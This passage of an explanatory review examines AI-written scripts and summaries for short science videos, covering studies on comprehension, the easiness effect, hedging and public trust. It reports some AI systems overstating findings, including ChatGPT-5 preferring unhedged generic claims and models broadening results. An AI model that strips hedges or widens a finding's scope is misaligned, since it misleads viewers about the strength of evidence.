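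The form of the opening may not matter much for people who stay for the answer. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, gave 217 American adults fact-checks of political rumors. Some saw a question as the headline, such as "Was Emmanuel Macron wearing an earpiece during the May 3rd debate?", and others saw a denial. Participants rated the rumor's accuracy from 0 to 10 before and after reading. For clearly false rumors, the average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.0 with the question and from 4.3 to 1.7 with the denial.

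The gap between the two headlines could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 1.5 points. The articles also gave a clear answer ("No, he wasn't"), which is easier to remember than the tentative answers in most explainer scripts.

The participants had agreed to read the article, so the experiment can't show what happens when people see only the question. Fazio and colleagues cite research showing that repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, and that the effect is smaller when the claim appears as a question. This suggests that questions are safer than false statements, but they may still do harm, especially if someone scrolls past several videos that all ask whether the same food could cause cancer.

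Viewers can easily leave a PaperTok video before it reaches the findings. If each scene lasts six or seven seconds, the findings begin 18 to 21 seconds in, and the closing scene that answers the hook begins after 42 to 49 seconds. Someone who leaves the diabetes video at ten seconds would take away a false general claim from the causal hook and a vague suspicion from the question hook. From the faithful hook, they would learn only that some women did well after diabetes in pregnancy, which is true. A writer can compare hooks by imagining that the video stops right after the first line.

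## Does a simpler, livelier version leave people better informed?

Viewers who watch a whole video can gain understanding, confidence or trust. Someone who understands the nap study could say who took part and why the result doesn't prove that naps help. Confidence is a viewer's belief that she can judge the claim herself, and trust is her belief in the finding or in the scientists behind it. A video that raised confidence and trust without improving understanding would make people easier to mislead.

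Most of the evidence comes from written summaries and human-made videos of two or three minutes. No published study seems to have tested what people understand or remember after watching a video of under a minute with an AI-written script.

### GPT-4 and a journal's own lay summaries

The journal *PNAS* asks authors for a short lay summary, called a significance statement, as well as an abstract. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared the two for 34,584 papers and found the significance statements only slightly simpler. He then had GPT-4 write significance statements from 800 of the abstracts, with instructions based on the journal's guidance to authors. Common words made up about 76% of GPT-4's statements and 70% of the authors' own.

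In two later experiments, American adults read a mix of both kinds of statement. In the first, 274 people rated the scientist behind each statement from 1 to 7. They rated scientists as more credible (4.72 versus 4.47) and trustworthy (4.70 versus 4.42) when they read GPT-4's version rather than the authors', but less intelligent (5.00 versus 5.15). The second experiment had 250 people and used 20 pairs of statements instead of five. The drop in perceived intelligence was about the same, but the gains in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to less than a tenth of a point and could be due to chance.

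Only the second experiment tested understanding. After each statement, people answered a multiple-choice question and then summarized the study in their own words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded these summaries for accuracy. The score combining both tasks was clearly higher after GPT-4's statements than after the authors', but most of the gain came from the AI-graded summaries. The multiple-choice results work out to roughly 65% correct after GPT-4's statements and 60% after the authors', a difference that could be due to chance.

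The graders did not know which version a person had read, but they may have favored answers that echoed GPT-4's phrasing. Another LLM, Gemini, wrote the multiple-choice questions so that both versions contained the answer, which meant no question could test a detail that GPT-4 had dropped. Markowitz also chose the pairs that differed most in their share of common words, so a typical pair would probably show a smaller gain.

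People's ratings of their own understanding rose much more than their comprehension scores did. They rated their understanding about one point higher on a 7-point scale after reading GPT-4's versions. The version they read explained about 9% of the variation in those ratings, but less than 2% of the variation in comprehension scores.

### When the human version is already plain

The GPT-4 statements were simpler than the authors' statements but still hard to read. They averaged 18 on the Flesch readability scale, where plain English scores 60 or more, and the authors' statements averaged 13. Both are about as hard to read as a typical scientific abstract, so the comparison did not include good plain writing.

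*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 human-written plain-language summaries of biomedical papers with LLM-written versions. The LLM wrote six versions of each summary from the paper's abstract, using prompts that stressed different qualities. The readers were 150 American crowd workers without medical training, who rated the summaries and answered the same multiple-choice questions whichever version they had read.

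Readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries than the LLM-written ones, even though readability formulas scored the LLM versions as easier and readers rated the two about equally. The amount readers could recall in their own words did not clearly differ between the two. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the versions the LLM had been asked to make simple.

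Only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses from crowd workers passed the team's stricter checks on attention and time, and the main comparison used all 1,346. Still, careless answers would usually make a difference between versions harder to detect rather than create one.

One possible explanation is that people add more of the background a newcomer needs. Guo and colleagues found that readers did somewhat better on the questions when they thought a summary gave the necessary background. This fits Eisenstadt's argument that translating research involves adding context. A summary made only of short words and sentences can score well on a readability formula and still leave out the explanation readers need to understand the result.

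A newer study was more favorable to AI. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay readers each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, the readers first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary tailored to the conversation. Average comprehension scores were 9.83 out of 12 with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones. Twenty-seven readers did better with AI and 13 did worse.

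The AI summaries may not explain the result. Readers had discussed each review before reading the AI version, and asking questions is a good way to learn. Everyone also did the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped, although the team found no steady improvement within either half. A short video offers neither advantage, because viewers all get the same script and can't ask questions.

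Tailoring also lowered the share of added explanations that an automatic checker could verify. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 wrote summaries with and without a profile of the reader. The checker found support for 64% of the explanations added to the ordinary summaries and 51% of those added to the tailored ones. It consulted only five excerpts from the medical literature, so an unverified explanation may well be true. But if added background helps people understand, a script writer has to check that background too, and much of it won't be in the paper.

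Readers' opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned. They rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine qualities that Chan and colleagues asked about, including faithfulness, but their ratings barely correlated with their comprehension scores. In the 2025 study, ratings did predict comprehension, but only weakly. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers preferred an LLM's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. It also warns that replacing terms such as "latent variables" with everyday paraphrases can make a text less precise. Readers who don't know the original term can't tell that anything is missing, so this kind of preference shows only that people felt they understood.

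### Enjoying a video and remembering it

Video widens the gap between liking a summary and learning from it. Bredbenner and Simon (2019), in *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, randomly assigned 538 people to one of four formats for research on HIV: the published abstract, a plain-language summary, a single graphic, or a video with drawings that lasted about two and a half minutes. The video's narrator read the plain-language summary aloud, so comparing the video with the written summary shows what a voice and pictures add.

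People enjoyed the videos and plain summaries much more than the published abstracts. Among people without science careers, the median enjoyment rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 3 for the videos, 2 for the plain summaries, and 1 or 0 for the abstracts, depending on the paper. People also felt they understood more after a video or plain summary, but scores on a six-question quiz generally differed little between formats. Where there was a clear difference, people scored higher after the videos and plain summaries.

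The quiz measured understanding only roughly, since five of its six questions were true or false and guessing would get many of them right. It covered only two papers. Bredbenner had made both videos and recruited participants partly through her own social media pages and science organizations, so many participants probably already liked science communication. Even so, the results suggest that most of the benefit to understanding came from the plain wording, which a script shares with a written summary, and that the pictures mainly made the videos more pleasant.

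For *The effect of research video abstract presentation style on viewer comprehension*, Li, O'Brien and Sinnamon (2023) showed 290 crowd workers human-made videos about social science papers, either animations or slideshows. Viewers found the animations more engaging but understood them no better than the slideshows. Across both styles, more engaged viewers had slightly lower comprehension scores. *Communicating research through video abstracts*, an infographic about the study, adds that less engaged viewers recalled more of the details, main ideas and cause-and-effect relationships.

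Entertainment may distract people from the content, but the correlation was weak, and nobody assigned viewers to be more or less engaged. Some crowd workers may have clicked high ratings without paying much attention, which would produce the same pattern. Other results from the same 290 people give some reason to suspect this. Viewers with no more than a high school education scored higher than the rest, while Li (2022), in *Communicating research*, reports that those with graduate degrees rated their own interest in and knowledge of the topics higher. Li also found that how much people said they had learned differed from how much they had understood.

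Shorter videos were associated with better scores, but that doesn't necessarily mean 45-second scripts would inform people better. The videos came from academic journals' YouTube channels and covered different topics, so the short ones may have had less to explain. A fair test would cut one video to several lengths and ask viewers of each version the same questions, including some about the caveats.

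The only study here that retested people on AI summaries after a delay is an undergraduate honors thesis, *Investigating How AI-Generated Summaries and Podcasts Influence Knowledge Retention and Comprehension* (Johal, 2026). Johal randomly assigned 101 business students to a ChatGPT summary, a podcast-style explanation from Google's NotebookLM, or a text based on expert-written material. The students took one quiz immediately and another about four hours later.

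| Format | Students | First quiz | Change by second quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | 41 | 6.49 | +1.00 |
| AI podcast | 28 | 7.21 | +0.36 |
| Human-written text | 32 | 7.31 | −0.38 |

The groups' first quiz scores did not differ significantly, but their changes over four hours did. The AI-text group improved more than the human-text group, though this is weaker evidence for AI text than it looks because the AI-text group started lowest and had the most room to improve. Its average on the second quiz was about 7.5, slightly below the podcast group's. Some questions on the second quiz also appear to have been easier, which would explain why students seemed to remember more after four hours than at first.

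Engagement did not predict the later scores, although the engagement questionnaire was unreliable in this sample. Confidence was a better predictor, as more confident students generally scored higher in all the groups. After four hours, though, this link was weaker among students who had used AI material. Johal suggests that such material may make it harder for people to notice what they have forgotten. The groups were small and this part of the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirming.

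### The easiness effect

People tend to find easy texts more credible than hard ones, feel more able to judge the texts' claims, and see less need for an expert. This is called the easiness effect.

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments for causal claims about medical issues. One version used many technical terms, and the other translated them into familiar words. People who read the easy version agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own judgment and had less desire to consult an expert. But the medical issues were equally complex in both versions, and judging them reliably still required expertise.

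*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) discusses two explanations. People may mistake an easy explanation for an easy subject, and so overrate their ability to evaluate it. Or they may find a smoothly written text familiar and pleasant, and take that feeling as a sign that the text is true. The line comparing a nap to charging your phone could have both effects, because it makes the brain sound simple and refers to something familiar.

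The team also ran what it describes as the first video test of the effect. They animated four psychology studies, making two videos of about two minutes for each, one in plain language and one that kept the abstract's scientific language. 179 German-speaking university students from other fields watched either the plain set or the scientific set. They rated their agreement with several statements on a scale of 1 to 7.

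| What students rated | Plain video | Scientific video |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can decide without more information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The plain videos raised trust and, to a smaller extent, confidence, but there was no clear sign that they made students more willing to act without more information. Students were cautious about that after either version, though the question mentioned talking to an expert, which may have reminded them to be careful. The students took no quiz, so the first row of the table shows only that the plain videos felt easier to understand.

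The plain videos didn't clearly increase engagement either. Students were about equally likely to say they would like, share or comment on the two kinds of video, and about equally interested in finding the full paper. The study measured intentions rather than behavior, and all the videos had the same cartoon style. Still, it offers little support for the idea that plain language alone makes a video spread.

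Before the main videos, Salzmann and colleagues showed about half the students a 4.5-minute animation that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it, but it made no measurable difference. Earlier researchers had tried telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial, or that the source was not credible, with partial success at best. Fact-checkers' warning labels on false but plausible claims did more, making readers more skeptical and keener to consult an expert. Even with the warnings, the easy versions persuaded people more than the difficult ones.

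If a finding is sound and the script is faithful, some extra trust is welcome, because people may act on good evidence they would otherwise have ignored. But making a script easier to follow also raises trust in it when it is false. A clear script about a weak study gains as much trust from its clarity as one about a strong study, and a general warning to be careful may not remove that effect.

The effect has limits. In one experiment that Salzmann and colleagues review, it appeared only when the information agreed with what people already believed. In another, people who read plain-language summaries were more interested in getting the full article than people who read scientific abstracts, although the effect should have made them less interested.

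A rival finding, the "scientificness effect", is that people trust a text more when it looks scientific, for instance because it has references and details of the method. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) compared the two influences in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* and found that looking scientific affected trust while easiness did not. Salzmann and colleagues think their cartoon format may have hidden scientific features that could have helped the harder videos. Making a text plain therefore may not always increase trust. The scientificness effect is still a concern for scripts, because a narrator can say "scientists found" without giving viewers any more reason to believe the claim.

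### Tense, hedges and how far people think a finding reaches

Two scripts that are equally easy to follow can leave people with different ideas of who a result applies to. *Generics in science communication* reports an experiment on this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers. A third were generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a third were in the past tense, and a third had a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that".

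People used 5-point scales to rate scope (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), credibility and impact (how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their thinking). The table shows how much each wording changed the average rating compared with the generic wording.

| Wording | Scope | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
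| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Averaged across all respondents, including 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the past tense made claims seem noticeably narrower in scope and slightly more credible, with almost no loss of impact. The published differences between groups imply that laypeople saw the past-tense claims as only about a quarter of a point narrower than the generics, and no more credible. The gain in credibility came mostly from the experts. For a public audience, the past tense probably helps somewhat less than the headline figures suggest, though it still reduces impact very little.

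The groups also disagreed about the scope of the generics themselves. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated it 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher.

The same rough calculation suggests that tense made almost no difference to how broadly the two models rated a claim. That could help explain why models' summaries readily change "reduced" to "reduces", although survey ratings may not reflect how a model writes. The figures for the models are also less certain than they look, because fifty runs of the same model are not independent.

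*Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) casts doubt on relying on tense at all. Readers in the study saw no difference in scope or importance between generic and past-tense headlines, though they rated generic headlines as slightly broader and more important than headlines with the word "some". The paper concludes that writers must state the limits of a finding explicitly. For example, the past-tense headline "Nurses who napped made fewer errors" could add "among 240 night-shift nurses" to show who took part.

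At the end of the survey in *Generics in science communication*, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% chose the past tense, and 6% chose the bare generic. DeepSeek also chose "suggests" in 56% of its runs, but ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52%. In one run, its stated reason was that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts.

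People preferred a hedge, although hedged claims had scored lowest for credibility. This mismatch arose partly because the survey combined two kinds of hedge. A third of the hedged sentences used "might", which participants criticized in their written comments. One wrote that a claim with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all". Many thought "the study suggests" was more balanced because it shows that there is evidence and that the evidence comes from a single study.

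That may not be the whole explanation. If "suggests" had not lowered credibility ratings, "might" would have had to lower them by about 0.4 points to produce the overall drop of 0.14. This is possible, but the published results don't separate the effects of the two words.

The two tasks also gave people different information. They knew how strong the result was when they chose a wording, so they could judge which sentence described it fairly, but they had only the sentence when they rated credibility. In that case, a hedge is a reasonable clue that the evidence is limited. Taken literally, "napping might help" is easier to believe than "napping helps", because it claims less. People who rate it lower are probably judging the strength of the evidence, rather than whether the sentence is true or the scientist is honest. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*,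 a literature review, notes that people may take tentative language as a sign of limited credibility. It also cites a study in which readers were less likely to make this assumption after reading a text that explained why it is wrong.

Hedging seems to make explanations somewhat less persuasive. In *Communicating scientific findings with the public*, Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid (2026) describe two experiments in which they corrected people's misconceptions about health using either tentative explanations ("evidence suggests") or assertive ones ("this is proven"). Both worked, but the assertive ones worked better. When the science is settled, as it is for many health myths, hedging makes a script less persuasive without making it more accurate. The nap study isn't settled science, so if "The study suggests that napping may help" convinces a viewer less than "Napping helps" would, that viewer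 has understood the evidence better.

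## How do researchers and the public judge the result?

If a video says "Napping helps" when the paper said "may help", the researchers who wrote the paper can notice the change, but a viewer who hasn't read it can't. Cristobal and colleagues tested PaperTok with both groups. Eighteen researchers each used it to make a video from one of their own papers. The same 18 and 100 members of the public also rated videos from PaperTok, SciSpace and PDFtoBrainrot, all based on other people's papers.

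### Authors and their own scripts

The 18 researchers were mostly doctoral students, and none was older than 34. Each spent about an hour on a video call with two team members, and making the video took about 20 minutes of that on average.

Sixteen of the researchers used one of PaperTok's four scripts exactly as Gemini had written it. When asked why they picked that script, they most often mentioned accuracy. One settled for a "less exciting" hook, saying the other scripts were not totally accurate. Another chose the script closest to how they would have pitched the project.

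The result of 16 out of 18 shows that most researchers could find a script they were willing to use, but it is weak evidence about how often Gemini misstates a paper, because each researcher could discard three scripts out of four. If half of all PaperTok scripts contained an error and the errors fell at random, 15 out of 16 researchers would still find at least one error-free script among their four. This is only a rough guide, since scripts about the same paper probably share some errors.

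The team did not score any scripts for errors, so the authors' approval is the only check on accuracy. They approved the scripts quickly, in front of people who had built the tool, and for videos that nobody had to publish. They might read more slowly before posting a video under their own names.

Nine of the 18 researchers felt that the video oversimplified their work. They generally accepted this as a result of fitting a long paper into a short video, and one called it "necessary". Another, whose paper was full of technical terms, said they "wouldn't blame the video too much".

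Cristobal and colleagues don't list what the videos left out, so it is hard to know how much to worry about the omissions. Viewers may be no worse off if a researcher only missed details she cared about, but brevity is a poor reason to leave out something they need to understand the finding. Even the nap study's main limitation fits into a single scene. Researchers may also judge videos of their own papers too leniently, because they can fill in missing details without noticing. For example, the nap study's author would hear "Nurses who napped made fewer errors" and remember that the nurses chose their own groups.

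How much an omission matters also depends on what the video is for, and the researchers had different uses in mind. Some thought 45 seconds was too short to explain a study and saw the video as a trailer for the paper. Others wanted to use it as a source of ideas for a blog post or a better video. Some would show it only to friends and colleagues who already knew some science. One thought such videos could make statistical results easier for people to act on, but warned researchers to be "very careful". That warning seems right, because a viewer who acts on a result needs to know more about the conditions under which it holds than one who is deciding whether to read the paper.

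The researchers were far more bothered by the pictures than by the scripts. A video about classrooms for children of mixed abilities showed glittery butterflies, and one about stereotypes in AI models showed chains. Some clips contained nonsense text that kept coming back no matter how often the researcher regenerated them. One researcher would have been "ashamed to share" the video with the people who had taken part in the research.

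These complaints don't show that the scripts were better than the pictures. Anyone can spot garbled text in a picture at a glance, but noticing that a script has changed "was" to "is" takes careful reading. The researchers could also rewrite any line of a script but had no reliable way to fix a clip, and several said this frustrated them.

### Ratings of the three tools

Each survey participant watched three videos about one paper, one from each tool, in random order. The papers came from the 2025 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and included one about a tool that helps people write songs with AI. The team randomly assigned each member of the public one of three papers and let the researchers choose. Participants rated each video from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities.

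PaperTok had the highest average on eight of the eleven measures. The clearest gap was in engagement, where it scored 3.91, compared with 2.94 for SciSpace and 2.92 for PDFtoBrainrot. People also found it the most entertaining (3.48) and were the most willing to watch more videos like it (3.50), but their willingness to share it averaged 3.05, almost exactly neutral.

PDFtoBrainrot's slang and video game footage made it more entertaining than SciSpace (2.81 versus 2.44), but no more engaging. Viewers also rated it lowest on informativeness and on every credibility question, including accuracy. PaperTok and SciSpace did not differ significantly on informativeness or any credibility question. For these viewers, then, a livelier video didn't have to seem less accurate, though liveliness unrelated to the research came with lower credibility.

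The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that PaperTok and SciSpace seemed equally accurate, because the test could have missed a small difference. A bigger concern is that only three of the videos came from PaperTok. With 118 raters, the averages are fairly dependable for the videos that people watched, but three other papers might have given different results.

PaperTok was also compared with weak alternatives. The science communicators had already doubted that anyone would watch SciSpace's videos, and the comparison included no videos made by people. The ratings therefore show that PaperTok held paid viewers' interest better than two automatic services did, but not how it would compare with a good human creator on TikTok.

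It is also unclear how much of PaperTok's lead came from its script, because PaperTok differed from its rivals in words, pictures and voice all at once. Viewers in the study by Li and colleagues found animations more engaging than slideshows, and a SciSpace video is close to a slideshow. One viewer called it "hard to follow because it just showed the research text as the video". Much of PaperTok's one-point advantage in engagement could therefore come from its moving pictures. The team could have cheaply separated the effect of the script from that of the pictures by playing PaperTok's script over SciSpace's pictures and SciSpace's script over PaperTok's, but it did not run that experiment.

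### Rating accuracy without the paper

The survey asked people how far they agreed that "the information presented in the video was accurate", but few of them can have known whether it was. The 100 members of the public came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had no particular reason to have read a conference paper on human-computer interaction. Even the 18 researchers were rating videos about somebody else's work. The people who wrote the three papers were best able to answer, but Cristobal and colleagues don't report asking them.

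When members of the public explained what made a video credible, six mentioned that it was easy to understand, four that it was engaging, and four that it looked polished. One said that PaperTok's video seemed more credible because it explained the topic thoroughly with pictures that "related directly" to it. Some viewers liked seeing the data in SciSpace's charts, but one found the text too small to read and therefore less credible, and another saw "random charts that might or might not be credible".

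These are reasonable clues when nothing else is available, since a careless producer will often be careless about facts as well. But the easiness effect would also predict that viewers rely on them. And if some viewers treat engagement as a sign of credibility, the accuracy rating partly measures engagement. PaperTok's script could have been less faithful than SciSpace's and still received the same rating.

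A better test would show half the viewers a script that keeps "may" and the study population, and the other half an otherwise identical script that drops them. If both versions got the same accuracy rating, the rating would be useless for detecting that kind of error. A missing hedge leaves no visible sign, unlike the mistakes that viewers of the PaperTok videos reacted to. One viewer said that a video was good until "the vertical layout was no longer appropriate".

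This group was probably better placed to judge than most TikTok viewers. Seventy of the 100 people had at least a bachelor's degree, and about two-thirds said they read about science at least weekly.

The choice of field also matters. Cristobal and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on human-computer interaction papers and early-career researchers. A viewer who misunderstands a songwriting tool loses very little. If the videos had been about drug trials, viewers might have wanted more evidence before calling a claim accurate, and the authors might have been less tolerant of oversimplification.

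### Does it matter that AI made the video?

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the use of AI for science communication" on a scale from 1 to 5. The public averaged 3.22, slightly above neutral, and the researchers 2.67, slightly below. The difference is only just statistically significant. Judging from the published figures, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point.

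The team also asked whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected people's opinion of them.

| Answer | Public (100 people) | Researchers (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the content less | 36 | 12 |
| No effect | 55 | 6 |
| Trusted the content more | 5 | 0 |
| Didn't know until now that AI was used | 4 | 0 |

36% of the public and 67% of the researchers reported less trust. Cristobal and colleagues compared the two groups across all four answers, and the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.1), partly because two of the answers drew very few responses. Comparing only "less trust" with everything else would give a p-value of about 0.03, but picking a test after seeing the results makes a chance finding more likely. The groups probably differ, but with only 18 researchers, the share of similar researchers who would report less trust could be anywhere from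 about 44% to 84%.

The researchers gave these survey answers before they tried PaperTok, so the answers don't reflect their opinion of the tool. They had just watched three AI-made videos, one of which played over video game footage. After using PaperTok, all 18 praised how easy and quick it was.

Researchers seem to be stricter because the video represents them. They wanted precise control over its words and visuals, and several thought small flaws would damage their credibility. One worried about looking "too AI-ish". Another complained that the voice seemed to ignore punctuation. Some of the science communicators had expected audiences to be just as harsh. One, a university communications manager, said an AI voice made it seem that "no one even worked on this".

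The public were more forgiving than that. Most said knowing about the AI made no difference, and they tended to object only when an obvious mistake drew their attention to it. But people don't always know what influences them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people think online content is less accurate when it carries an AI label, though the label's other effects were limited. The paper cites earlier work in which people doubted headlines labeled as AI-generated, even when they were true or written by a human, because they assumed AI had done everything. If the same happens with videos, a script that its author has checked line by line could lose as much trust as one that nobody has read.

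Researchers and the public both mentioned that AI can invent or distort facts, and both accepted it in a supporting role if a person checks the output. Three members of the public wanted that person to be an expert. Both groups also liked PaperTok's closing screen, which credits the original paper.

Researchers disagreed more among themselves. One thought AI use "shouldn't be vilified" as long as researchers double-check the results. Another said AI is never reliable enough to capture all the nuance science communication needs. A third was concerned about human illustrators and science communicators, a concern that better accuracy would not address.

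### Attitudes in larger surveys

Larger and more representative surveys cover AI in general or as a source of scientific information, not short videos. Even for written summaries, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM or Human?* that little is known about how readers perceive those written by LLMs.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About half (48.8%) at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 25.6% agreed that it can tell true from false. These views are compatible, since a system could usually be right without being able to recognize when it is wrong. Most respondents (74.4%) agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that "sounded real".

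That knowledge might not help much with an explainer script. People who ask a chatbot a question know they are dealing with AI and can ask again, but a viewer may not realize that an AI wrote the narrator's words. Four people in the PaperTok survey did not, even though all three of their videos were AI-made.

People in Switzerland seem wary of AI as a source on science. The University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* reports that almost half of respondents to the 2025 Science Barometer survey did not consider AI a reliable source of information on science, or tended not to. Only a few trusted it a lot. The survey reached 1,548 people, but the university asked only a random half of them about AI, so the result rests on fewer than 800 answers, which is still many more than PaperTok's 100.

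An older German survey had similar results. In 2023, Wissenschaft im Dialog, a nonprofit that regularly polls attitudes to science, found that 44% of people distrusted programs such as ChatGPT to convey scientific content, 16% trusted them, and a third were undecided. Among people aged 14 to 29, 45% trusted them.

The German figure for young people is notable because they are also the most likely to get science from TikTok. But AI changes a lot in three years, and trusting ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean viewing AI favorably overall. In the American survey, 18- to 25-year-olds were the age group most likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society (57.4%, compared with 44.1% of people aged 65 and over). The two surveys don't contradict each other, because they covered different age groups and countries and asked different questions. Still, given both results, it is unsafe to assume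 that young viewers will accept everything in an AI-made video.

The largest recent study of researchers' views on using AI is *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026). It uses the answers of 3,785 doctoral students in the sciences, engineering and medicine to a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*. The survey asked how comfortable they were with using AI for tasks including designing experiments, analyzing data, writing an article and summarizing the literature.

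Angelini and Lyrvall found that the students' attitudes toward AI depended on the task. They suggest that people decide where AI is acceptable based on what they are willing to delegate and who is responsible for the result. The students had volunteered for the survey, so they may not be typical. They were also thinking of AI as a help with their own work, and someone who is happy to have AI summarize other people's papers may feel differently about a summary of her own.

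### The dispute over the ACM Digital Library

A dispute in computing was about that difference. Just before the holidays in 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that publishes much of the field's research, added AI-generated summaries to the pages of papers in its Digital Library. SciSummary, the company that supplies the summaries, says they cover more than 300,000 papers. If one summary in a hundred contained an error, about 3,000 papers would be affected.

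The pages showed the AI summary by default, and readers had to click a tab to see the authors' abstract. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, posted an example that spread widely on social media. Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, calls the default "a terrible idea". He sits on the library's board and says nobody had told the board about it.

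ACM soon went back to showing the authors' abstracts first. It kept the summaries but now clearly labels them as AI-generated and gives the date the system produced each one. It had also asked for feedback on individual summaries and said it regularly audits them for invented content.

Authors objected to mistakes and to losing the most prominent place on their papers' pages. An author who posts as wilbowma reported checking several summaries and finding that all of them contained "subtle inaccuracies" that could easily mislead even experts. In the same post, wilbowma urged other authors to check their summaries and complain to ACM.

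The charge is serious, but the post lists none of the errors, and no one seems to have published an error count for the whole library. Nelson also warns that the backlash he saw is anecdotal, because people rarely post about a feature they find acceptable. The dispute does show that many authors cared a great deal about small errors in summaries of their work.

The researchers who tried PaperTok were much calmer, although they came from the same field. (The paper in Fiesler's example was from the same CHI conference as the three in PaperTok's survey.) The most obvious difference is that PaperTok's users chose to make a video, picked the script and could change it, while ACM's authors discovered a finished text on their official page. But control can't be the whole explanation, because PaperTok's users generally didn't mind other people making videos about their papers without asking. They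 compared this to journalists or bloggers covering published research, though two wanted to be notified so they could check for mistakes.

The audience may matter more. A video for the public doesn't replace anything the author has written, but ACM's summaries appeared where the abstract belonged. Their readers were the author's colleagues, who need precise claims and might cite the paper based on what they read there.

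Nelson offers two explanations. He first compares the summaries to the "uncanny valley", the idea that an almost human face is more disturbing than an obvious cartoon. Authors don't mind when software picks keywords or extracts citations, and they tolerate its mistakes, but writing abstracts is their job, so an almost correct abstract feels wrong to them. He also suggests that once authors know AI wrote an abstract, they will find fault with the phrasing even if the facts are right.

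Nelson's other explanation is what the novelist Michael Crichton called the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect". People notice the errors when a newspaper covers a subject they know well, but still trust its coverage of everything else. Nelson suspects that authors do the same with AI, condemning summaries of their own work while finding summaries useful for getting through the jargon of other fields.

He takes this as a reason to offer several summaries for different audiences and let authors edit them, and he expects some simplifications, "if not outright errors", in versions for high school students. In Crichton's story, though, the reader is right about the article she understands and wrong to trust the rest. If authors find real errors in summaries of their own papers, summaries in other fields probably contain similar errors that those authors can't recognize. Their complaints would then be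 better evidence about accuracy than outsiders' satisfaction, even if some complaints are about style.

Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, has received a similar complaint. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* reports that an author objected to AI-generated questions and answers and to the lack of an easy way to correct them. Elsevier replied that the material came from a short trial, that it had labeled the text as AI-generated, and that links to the sources encouraged users to verify the content. Researchers using a publisher's website may well check the sources, but most viewers of a short video probably won't.

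Nelson later tried reading as an outsider himself. The biology preprint server bioRxiv offers AI summaries at different reading levels for some papers, and he looked at those for a paper on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. The original abstract had 219 words, the AI summary for experts had 107, and the one for general readers had 88, a little over half the length of a PaperTok script. Nelson, who had last studied biology in high school some 40 years earlier, found the shortest version the easiest to follow. When he asked himself whether the summaries were good, he could only answer "I guess so", because he had nothing to judge them against.

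## What makes a short script more faithful?

Like Nelson, most viewers of a short video have nothing to judge it against, so the script needs to be checked against the paper. This can happen while the model writes, in an automatic check afterward, or in a human review before release. Nearly all the evidence on these safeguards comes from longer texts without hooks.

### Instructions for the model

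In the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, lowering the model's temperature made its output more faithful, but a general request for accuracy made it less faithful. Zorcic and colleagues got better results by listing the details to keep.

The list for a script could be based on the kinds of broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. The model would say who took part, report results in the past tense, and leave out any advice that isn't in the paper. It would also state the type of study and keep the paper's hedge, perhaps as "the study suggests", which readers preferred. Nobody seems to have tested such a list on scripts.

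There is good evidence from longer texts that instructions about scope can improve faithfulness. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied reports that models wrote from many web sources. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it has some support in the sources but is stronger or broader than they justify. GPT-5 rated each report's main conclusions from 1 (faithful as written) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A 3 means the conclusion holds only with an important change, for example to its scope or certainty.

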